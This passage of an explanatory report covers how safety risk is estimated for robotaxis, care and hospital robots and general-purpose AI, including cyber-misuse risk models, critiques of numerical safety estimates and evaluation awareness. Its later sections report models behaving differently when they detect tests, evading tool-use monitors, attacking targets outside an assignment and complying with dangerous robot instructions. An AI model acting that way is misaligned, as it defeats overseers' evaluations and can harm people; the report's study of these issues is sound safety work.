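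Robotaxis also sometimes drive empty, which uncontroversially prevents injuries because there is no occupant to hurt in a crash. In Jang's comparison, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes that deploy airbags have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars are not the main reason for Waymo's lower injury rate.

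### Who bears the remaining risk?

A system that causes less harm in total than people do can still cause kinds of harm that people rarely cause. Teoh and colleagues describe a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian, probably making the injuries worse. The incident counts as one more injury in a crash rate, although most human drivers who had just hit someone would have stopped and got out.

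The total can also fall while one group's risk rises. In the care home, a lifting robot could prevent many back injuries among carers but drop slightly more residents than the carers did. If the home counted all injuries together, it would find fewer overall, even though the carers' benefit came with a greater risk to residents.

Waymo's record shows no such trade-off between types of road user. Compared with human drivers, its injury crash rate was 93% lower for pedestrians, 86% lower for cyclists and 82% lower for motorcyclists. In Teoh and colleagues' earlier, smaller sample, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that estimate rested on three crashes. Its interval ran from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high, too wide to show whether Waymo was better or worse.

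The benefit is spread less evenly among people in cars, with Waymo's passengers gaining more than the people driving around them. Airbags deployed in Waymo's own vehicles 95% less often than in human drivers' vehicles. Crashes in which only another vehicle's airbag deployed fell by roughly half, an estimate made by subtracting crashes in which the Waymo's own airbag deployed from those in which any vehicle's did.

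The risk to smaller groups is much harder to check. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. If 5 of Waymo's 7 crashes had involved wheelchair users, compared with 3 of the 93 for human drivers, the risk to wheelchair users would be two thirds higher than with human drivers, while the reduction for pedestrians overall would still be 93%. The crash record could not establish that higher risk, because a fleet no more dangerous to wheelchair users than human drivers would have at least 5 such crashes 18% of the time. A developer would have to test specifically how its cars behave around wheelchair users.

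Of the four rationales, a positive risk balance protects wheelchair users least because it considers only the total risk. MEM limits the risk to an individual, so it would protect wheelchair users if analysts calculated their risk separately. ALARP would require a fix for poor wheelchair detection if the cost was reasonable, even if the average risk was low.

### The cost of waiting

Those who favour faster deployment answer that delay also harms people, although nobody can identify them. When its cars had driven about 170 million miles and were adding over 4 million a week, Waymo estimated that they were preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, pausing for a year would lead to about 45 more such crashes. Waymo also cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than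 waiting years for much safer ones.

The estimate assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile by an average human driver. By Waymo's own injury rates, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injuries rose. But a trip by a passenger who would otherwise have walked or caught a bus takes no car off the road, so it adds a little risk.

The argument also needs evidence that the particular system is safer, and such evidence mostly comes from driving. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Releasing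 it early would increase deaths. Waymo's record strongly supports letting the company expand on similar roads, but gives little reason to trust a new company's system.

Early deployment can even delay the benefits. Teoh and colleagues note that the Cruise crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian were enough to shut down both companies' programmes. The public evidently doesn't judge by averages alone. A company can also keep its cars on the road while it fixes how they behave after hitting someone, so the choice usually isn't between a flawed fleet and none.

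Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough before each release, using a safety case that aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". It uses the crash statistics afterwards as a check, not as proof that the cars are safe enough.

### What other robots would need

Even among robotaxis, the record covers mainly one company. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that operators must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that were or may have been police-reportable, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a comparable crash rate from them. They want regulators to require mileage by month and location, and to record whether anyone was supervising.

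Waymo's crash record can be compared with that of human drivers because a federal rule requires crash reports, the company publishes its exposure (the miles its cars drive), and police forces have counted human crashes for decades. A similar comparison for warehouse, delivery or humanoid robots would need equivalents of all three sources. Miles would be a suitable measure of exposure for a delivery robot on a pavement, but of little use for a humanoid that spends the day beside one bed. Its operator would have to record how many times it lifts a person, or how many hours it spends within reach of one.

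The human error rate may be the hardest part of the comparison to establish. To judge the lifting robot, a care home needs to know how often carers drop residents, including drops that cause no serious injury. If carers report half of their drops and the robot logs all of its own, a robot that drops residents exactly as often as the carers do will appear to be twice as dangerous.

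## Risk models for general-purpose AI

A hospital's delivery robot has one job in one building, so an engineer can list most of the ways it could hurt someone. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed task. The same model can help a nurse plan shifts and help a criminal write malicious software (malware). The malware harms nobody unless the criminal decides to attack, chooses a victim and gets past the victim's defences. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks.

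General-purpose AI also has almost no accident record. Waymo can count crashes per mile, but the AI disasters that worry researchers most have not happened, and records of ordinary cyberattacks rarely show whether the attacker used AI. Jackson and colleagues expect that attacks made without AI, which are needed for comparison, will become hard to find as attackers adopt AI in ways that outsiders can't see.

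### Six steps from a benchmark to an annual loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to estimate such risks anyway. They developed it on cyberattacks, and it has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Published categories give 560 combinations, and the analysts keep a few that are realistic, common in the past or likely to become easier with AI.
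2. Break each scenario into parts that someone can estimate. The expected annual loss is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. The analysts then divide the probability of success into the steps an attack needs.
3. Estimate every part for a world without AI. This baseline comes from incident records and expert review.
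4. Tie each part to an indicator, usually a benchmark. Its tasks should resemble the step, have a clear order of difficulty, and include some that the best models can't yet solve.
5. Ask experts how each estimate changes with AI. If a given task is the hardest that the AI can reliably solve, how likely is the attacker to succeed at this step?
6. Combine the answers and compare the total with the baseline.

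If B is the AI's level on the benchmark, the probability that the whole attack succeeds is:

P(success | B) = p₁(B) × p₂(B) × … × pₙ(B)

Each p assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, as in an event tree.

In step 5, every expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those bounds. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them privately. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings rather than produce agreement.

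In step 6, software fits a curve to each expert's answers, draws many random values from the curves and calculates the loss for each draw. This gives a range of losses instead of a single figure. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the curve's mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are its ends and m is its peak. If an expert's curve for attempts per year runs from 1 to 20 and peaks at 2, the mean is 4.8, more than twice the most likely value. A few very high values can therefore make up most of the total.

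To test whether their reviewers read the baseline figures critically, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities that one cybersecurity expert had to check. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring about the baseline, where past attacks provide some evidence, but it doesn't show that experts can judge the effect of an AI that nobody has used yet.

### What the experts estimated

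An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), tried the elicitation on one step of an attack. In this step, a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company's systems has to develop and deploy working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

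The indicator was Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle has a *first-solve time*, the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts considered five puzzles, with first-solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. They estimated that the AI models of early 2025 would raise the group's chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that saturated Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

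If nothing else about the attack changed, an increase from 25% to 40% would multiply the expected loss by 1.6, and an increase to 65% would multiply it by 2.6. But AI may also make attacks more frequent or more damaging, so every part of the scenario needs an estimate.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine complete scenarios, from amateur email fraud to state espionage. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. One scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, required about 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts.

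The estimated loss with the best AI of autumn 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. In the ransomware scenario, where both human and simulated experts gave estimates, the humans expected a much larger increase, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

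### How wide ranges multiply

A toy calculation shows why the totals are so uncertain. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an expert gives these invented probabilities for an attacker with AI:

| Step | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Run the malware | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Steal the data | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| All three | 0.3% | 2.4% | 19.2% |

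The high estimate for each step is four times the low one, but for the whole attack it is 64 times the low one. With 1,000 attempts a year and $1 million of damage per success, the annual loss is between $3 million and $192 million. If the low estimates are also the baseline without AI, the expert's answers are consistent with anything from no effect to a 64-fold increase in annual loss.

If the errors in the three estimates were unrelated, all three would be unlikely to be too high at once. Assuming unrelated errors, and ranges that are equally uncertain in both directions, narrows the result to between about 0.7% and 8%, or $7 million to $80 million. But the errors are probably related, because an expert who overrates AI will overrate it at every step, and a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

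In each draw, the software in the 2025 studies takes all the values from the same expert, which preserves some of the correlation between parameters. Modelling the rest is laborious. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have 10 possible pairwise correlations and ten have 45, and that most current models assume independence.

### From a solved puzzle to a real attack

Converting a benchmark score to a probability is the weakest step in the method. The experts in the pilot all looked at the same puzzles and accepted the same premise about which ones the AI could solve, but they disagreed about what this meant for a real attack. The organisers had split them into two groups, and the table gives each group's final estimates of the chance of success for the first four puzzles.

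| Hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% to 29% | 25.5% to 30% |
| 42 minutes | 35% to 45% | 27% to 28% |
| 123 minutes | 32% to 45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55% to 60% | 33% |

Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B replied that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while writing real malware means solving many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use an AI well. For the 244-minute puzzle, the increase over the baseline that Group A expected was about four times Group B's. The groups don't disagree about the benchmark score, so running the benchmark more often wouldn't settle this.

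The close agreement within each group is also weak evidence. By the fourth puzzle, Group A had three experts and Group B had two, with 15 minutes per puzzle to read, estimate, talk and revise. On the easiest puzzle, one member of Group B lowered their estimate from 75% to 30% after the discussion. If the organisers had put everyone in one group, the final range might have been narrower with no more evidence behind it.

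First-solve times also don't reliably indicate how useful a skill is to a criminal. Two members of Group A gave lower estimates for the 123-minute puzzle than for the 42-minute one. One explained that the longer puzzle was more tedious but took less creativity.

Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of this kind won't help. They recommend *uplift studies*, in which some people attempt a realistic task with AI and others without it. Such studies directly measure how much AI helps, but they are expensive, apply only to existing models and can't realistically recreate a state's espionage operation.

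### When a new model goes off the scale

The 2025 estimates apply only to models within the range the experts considered. Once a model solves every task in the benchmark, any better model gets the same risk estimate.

AI's ability to complete cybersecurity tasks on its own has been growing quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures this ability by how long the tasks would take a human. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute cut the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the first rate gives almost a threefold increase and the second almost a sixfold one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack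 simulations*.

The institute also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks for an AI to break into. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts took five months to build the hardest one, Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network has no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

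The Zero Energy indicator went from unsolved to saturated without any intermediate scores. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra can both solve all of Cybench, the 2025 estimates also assign them the same risk, although only one of them can break into the Zero Energy network.

The obvious remedy is a harder benchmark, and one exists. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company reports success rates on FrontierCyber, which tests models on real software and hardware:

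| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

FrontierCyber still distinguishes between the two models, and better models could score higher on it. But Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. The experts' question is based on the assumption that an AI that can solve a hard task can also solve easier ones. Summarizing these models by the hardest task they can solve would therefore be misleading, and analysts would need a different question as well as new estimates.

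An analyst also cannot use Zero Energy's 100% in the risk model as the probability that an attack succeeds. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company's staff might notice and stop the intrusion within the five hours that the fastest run took.

The institute also switched off the model's safeguards. The 2025 estimates likewise assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, and Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability of access once safeguards improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The probability of access also depends on how many times an attacker can try and how many accepted requests the attack needs,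 so the remaining 8.5% can't be used as that probability. If each try were independent, an attacker who needed one accepted request would have an even chance of getting it within eight tries, while the chance of getting ten accepted in a row would be close to zero.

Other parts of the model, such as the number of attempts per attacker, may need to change more than the probability of success. In the 2025 results, the number of attempts was never the main reason for an increase in risk, partly because the simulated experts thought attackers lacked the infrastructure to make more. But the fastest run cost about $50 in computing, and cheap attacks that run without human help make that assumption doubtful.

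### Rough numbers or false precision?

Murray and colleagues argue that uncertain numbers are worth publishing because other experts can see exactly which ones they disagree with. A numerical prediction is also much easier to prove wrong than a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't rise, something in the model needs correcting.

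In the researchers' espionage scenario, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would slow down skilled spies, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its mean, so part of the reduction came from how they made the estimates. Readers could find this problem because the researchers published the calculation. Without it, they might have believed the final figure.

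Jackson and colleagues describe a 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling where several of the 22 experts worried about false precision, in which added detail can make a model look more accurate even though the extra numbers are guesses. Most models also cover only a few scenarios, so their totals may be lower bounds on the risk. Using simulated experts is circular, because a language model is estimating the danger of language models. Predictions of catastrophes also can't be checked against a record of past ones.

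How serious these objections are depends on the decision. Like the hospital choosing a robot, a company can compare defences without knowing the total risk, as long as the errors affect each defence equally. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models with different assumptions, because models that give different totals may still identify the same defence as the most effective. But if a regulator set a limit of $50 million a year, the toy calculation couldn't show whether the risk was above or below it.

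Regulators have begun to ask for risk models without specifying how to build them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, which it doesn't define. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those methods are. They suggest updating risk models when a much more capable AI appears, rather than on a fixed schedule.

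AI companies' safety frameworks still rely mainly on capability thresholds. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. That advice is reasonable even without an estimate of the annual loss, because a company can fix network weaknesses before anyone knows how many attackers will look for them.

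California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An expected annual loss can't show how likely such an event is, as with the two hospital robots that had the same expected loss. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the most extreme losses separately, which would require experts to estimate the probabilities for which they have the least evidence.

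## Arguments that numbers cannot settle safety

Some critics of risk models argue that no estimate can show that a robot or an AI model is safe. This goes further than disagreeing about a probability, since experts who disagree can still accept that a better estimate would help. The critics' arguments undermine some estimates much more than others.

### Hazards that nobody listed

An engineer estimates how often a hospital's delivery robot will injure someone by adding up the scenarios in a risk model. A critic can object:

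1. A scenario that isn't on the engineer's list adds nothing to the total, however likely it is.
2. Nobody can show that the list is complete for a learned policy in a building full of people.
3. So even if every number in the model is right, the total may be only a lower limit on the risk.

A panel of the American Physical Society found a gap of this kind in the US reactor safety study of 1975. The study's estimates of deaths covered only the first 24 hours after an accident, so they left out cancers that radioactive caesium might cause years later. Adding a category for everything else, as Kaplan and Garrick suggested, doesn't solve the problem, because the probability assigned to that category is a guess.

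The best reply is to look for limits that hold in every scenario. A 3 kg robot that can't move faster than 0.5 metres per second has at most ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 0.375 joules of kinetic energy. That is about a quarter of the contact limit for a healthy adult's chest, so the robot can't exceed that limit even in a collision that nobody foresaw. Limiting the robot's kinetic energy doesn't prevent other accidents, such as a patient tripping over it or a kettle being knocked off a table.

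Counting injuries in service doesn't depend on a list of known hazards, because the count includes injuries from causes nobody thought of. If a fleet of hospital robots runs for 3 million hours without a serious injury, the 95% upper confidence limit on the serious injury rate is one per million hours for all causes together, as long as conditions stay the same. But hospitals have to put the robots to work before they can get this evidence.

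Near misses give earlier evidence of how incomplete a list of hazards is. Suppose staff record 400 near misses, and 8 of them are each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next near miss will be of a new kind is then 8/400, or 2%. This estimate can show that the list needs more work, but not how badly the missing hazards could hurt someone.

### When the model is wrong

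An estimate of a very small risk is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Since any reasoning may contain a mistake, the possibility of a mistake can contribute far more risk than the estimate itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula, in which X means that the harm occurs and A means that the argument for the estimate is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

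Suppose a model puts a robot's chance of killing someone in a year at 1 in 100 million. The model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000. The total risk is 0.00000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001, or about 11 in 100 million. Ten of those 11 come from the possibility that the model is wrong. Making the robot ten times as safe according to the model would lower the total only to about 10 in 100 million.

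A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals make dosing errors in 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though such mistakes can kill. In 1954, American physicists expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had omitted a reaction involving one form of lithium from their model.

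The safety report for a particle collider in New York State put the chance of creating a form of matter that could destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The report relied on an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion, so a flawed safety argument can still reach the right conclusion.

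A mistake in an estimate close to zero is more likely to have made it too low than too high, because almost any other value is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) therefore treats very low estimates for leading-edge experiments as unreliable whenever the estimate is more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

The problem matters much less for moderate risks, where it might change an estimate from 10% to 10.001%. It can still matter for an ordinary robot if the model has a good chance of being wrong. The hospital's model predicted one broken hip in 500 years if the sensors fail independently and one in about 46 years if they share a cause of failure. An engineer who thinks the two cases are equally likely should expect one in about 83 years.

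The best reply is to combine independent lines of evidence. If two separate arguments support the robot's 1 in 100 million, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The possibility of a mistake then adds almost nothing to the total risk. For example, in a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, physicists first argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate. In case that was wrong, they also argued that stable black holes of the dangerous kind would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

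However, two arguments can share a flaw, just as two sensors can share a cause of failure. If 5% of each argument's possible flaws also affect the other, the chance that both are wrong rises from 1 in a million to about 51 in a million. The robot's total risk is then about 1.5 in 100 million, still much lower than 11 in 100 million. A fault tree and a simulation that use the same list of hazards may share much more than 5% of their possible flaws.

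Ord and colleagues also apply the objection to their own paper. Their main example raises a reported risk from one in a billion to about one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong to raise it, the best estimate is still about one in 10 million, which is 100 times the reported figure.

### When experts assess the same plant

The 1975 reactor study, led by Norman Rasmussen, estimated that a US reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It put a person's annual chance of dying from an accident at any of 100 plants below 1 in 5 billion. In 1978, a review group appointed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

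Later analyses disagreed about the probabilities. A 1982 report by the company Science Applications found the study's probabilities too low. A report from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, found Science Applications' figures too high by a factor of 30.

In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave 15 teams the same nuclear plant tasks and asked them to estimate how likely the operators were to make mistakes. The estimates differed by orders of magnitude, and teams that used the same method also disagreed. In a later European exercise, seven teams assessed one ammonia storage plant and gave widely different frequencies for the same accidents.

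Competent teams can study the same plant and reach very different estimates of its risk, and the available evidence often can't show which team is right. Sceptics therefore conclude that a regulator who relies on one team's number is relying partly on the choice of team.

A range of estimates can still be enough for a decision. Suppose one team expects a meltdown every 1,000 reactor-years and another expects one every 30,000. If the limit is one every 100,000, the plant fails on either estimate. The disagreement matters only if the limit falls between the two estimates, for instance at one every 10,000. The regulator then knows that the decision depends on which team is right.

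A team can also correctly identify how accidents happen without correctly estimating how often they happen. The 1975 study concluded that reactors were more likely to lose coolant through a small break than a large one, and that operators' responses mattered. Both points proved important in March 1979, when the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown. Despite the criticism, the method remained in use, and in the 1990s every US nuclear plant submitted an assessment of this kind.

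The spread between teams' estimates is still not a reliable measure of uncertainty, because all the teams can make the same mistake. The 1975 study listed tsunamis but judged the risk negligible, since designers had to allow for the largest waves. In 2011, a tsunami overtopped the defences of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that many accidents result from the way parts, software and people interact, even though every part does what its designers specified. Analysts usually build fault trees from parts that fail, so a probability calculated from failure rates leaves these accidents out, even if every rate is right.

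Her alternative, *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. In one task from the RoboHarm benchmark, a person tells a robot to put a can on a burner, and the can holds compressed air. An analyst could apply the method in four steps:

1. Define the loss and the hazard. The loss is an injury from an exploding can. The hazard is a pressurised container on a hot surface.
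2. Draw who controls what. A resident instructs the robot and turns the burner on and off. A language model moves the robot's arm and receives camera images.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because a controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. Putting the can on the burner is unsafe if the burner is hot or someone may turn it on. Failing to remove the can is unsafe too.
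4. Explain how each unsafe action could come about. The model may recognise the can without working out what heat will do to it, while the resident assumes that the robot would object to anything dangerous.

The cameras, motors and burner all work. In Sun and colleagues' tests on the real robot, models refused in only 8 of 254 trials of this task and a similar one, in which the robot puts a power bank in water. Claude Opus 5.5 usually called the can a spray can in its first note but still complied.

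Across all five tasks, only 12 of 214 safety refusals came after the robot had started, and in 11 of those the warning sign was legible in the first image. Models seem to check for danger once and rarely check again. An analyst using STPA might therefore require a second check before the robot puts anything on the burner, or allow only cookware there, while a fault tree of broken motors and cameras would not lead to either requirement.

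However, once an analyst has thought of this sequence, it can go into an event tree like any other. The analyst would need to estimate how often people give such an instruction, how often the model complies and how often the burner is on. Leveson doubts that anyone can assign meaningful probabilities to software errors, because software doesn't wear out. But on Littlewood and Strigini's account, particular events trigger design faults, and those events have a frequency, even if it is hard to measure.

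STPA also leaves the practical problem of setting priorities. An engineer who has found 60 unsafe control actions and can fix only ten has to decide which matter most, and that takes at least a rough judgement of likelihood. This weakens Leveson's case for giving up numbers, though her argument is still a good reason to look beyond failing parts.

### Machines that behave differently when tested

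Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut emissions mainly during the test. AI models may also change their behaviour during a test, without being programmed to. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. It differs from overfitting to a benchmark, which doesn't require a model to recognise the test.

The argument against safety scores runs as follows:

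1. A score predicts harm in use only if the model behaves in use as it did in the test.
2. Many models can tell tests from real use.
3. Some of them change their behaviour when they do.
4. A safety score may therefore be wrong by an unknown amount, and more trials of the same kind won't correct it.

There is good evidence for the second premise. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. They report the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three families of closed models. Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents, which is closer to controlling a robot.

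Some of models' evaluation awareness is just recognition of a format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models, and the best scored 0.714. When they varied the prompt's format separately from its purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped below chance.

Researchers also asked the models directly in these experiments, so the results don't show how often a model detects a test without being asked. Searching a model's output for remarks about tests can miss this awareness too. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models they studied, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. Anthropic likewise describes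 evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as significant and "not always verbalized".

### Which way the scores are wrong

A robot that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Suppose it recognises 80% of tests, and refuses 90% of dangerous instructions when it recognises a test and 50% when it doesn't. Its measured refusal rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, so we would expect it to accept 180 of every 1,000 dangerous instructions. In a home where it never suspects a test, it would accept 500.

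In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that models that mention being tested often behave more safely. But it also cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed such remarks in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on the answers.

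The bias can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, note that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it sees no real consequences. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took a request to be a test of its abilities rather than of its limits.

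Nayan and colleagues call test results an optimistic upper bound on safety, but their own figures don't clearly support this. Across 35 models, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests was 18.0%. Telling models in the prompt that a grader would assess the answer lowered the rate to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. By this measure, models were about as cautious when told they were being tested as when told the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model but hardly changed the average.

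A model can also be mistaken about what is real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in simulated hacking exercises, the UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack targets outside its assignment. Astra often considered that the targets might be simulated. If it attacks only simulated targets, the result exaggerates the danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then acted out of bounds. A robot that made this mistake in a real kitchen could hurt someone.

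On balance, the evidence suggests that safety scores overstate safety more often than they understate it. The size of the error varies so much between models and tests that no standard correction would work.

Some evaluators already limit their conclusions for this reason. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at its highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that Astra was well or badly aligned. Heidari and colleagues mention another outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment.

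### Testing without an obvious test

One reply is to make tests hard to distinguish from use. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continuing from the same point. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a reduction of 53%. Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these tasks. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned it, the reduction was about 57%, so those tasks don't explain Astra's better result. Astra might still have behaved better because it recognised the possibility of a test without mentioning it.

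Researchers can sometimes also suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators usually can't do this because it requires access to the model's internals.

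Monitoring a model in service avoids the problem of artificial tests because it records what the model does for real users. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it uses tools, but Astra could sometimes evade these monitors when researchers told it to, so an absence of alarms does not prove that the model behaved well. Robots have an advantage over chatbots because engineers can fit a separate speed limiter or stopping function that works whether or not the robot's policy detects a test.

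### Deciding without a number

A hospital that rejects every risk estimate still has to choose between using the robot and leaving the work to porters. If it keeps the porters, it is acting as if the robot's benefits don't justify its risk. Similarly, a care home that declines the lifting robot's second grip sensor because of its cost is acting as if preventing a death is worth less than £4 million.

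*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares decisions about AI with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The paper argues that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to work with rough and contested probabilities.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks leaving out numbers avoids assumptions, but it doesn't make a particular number trustworthy. Some decisions also need very little precision. A household can keep pressurised cans off the burner without knowing whether they would explode one time in ten or one time in a thousand.

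### Safety cases

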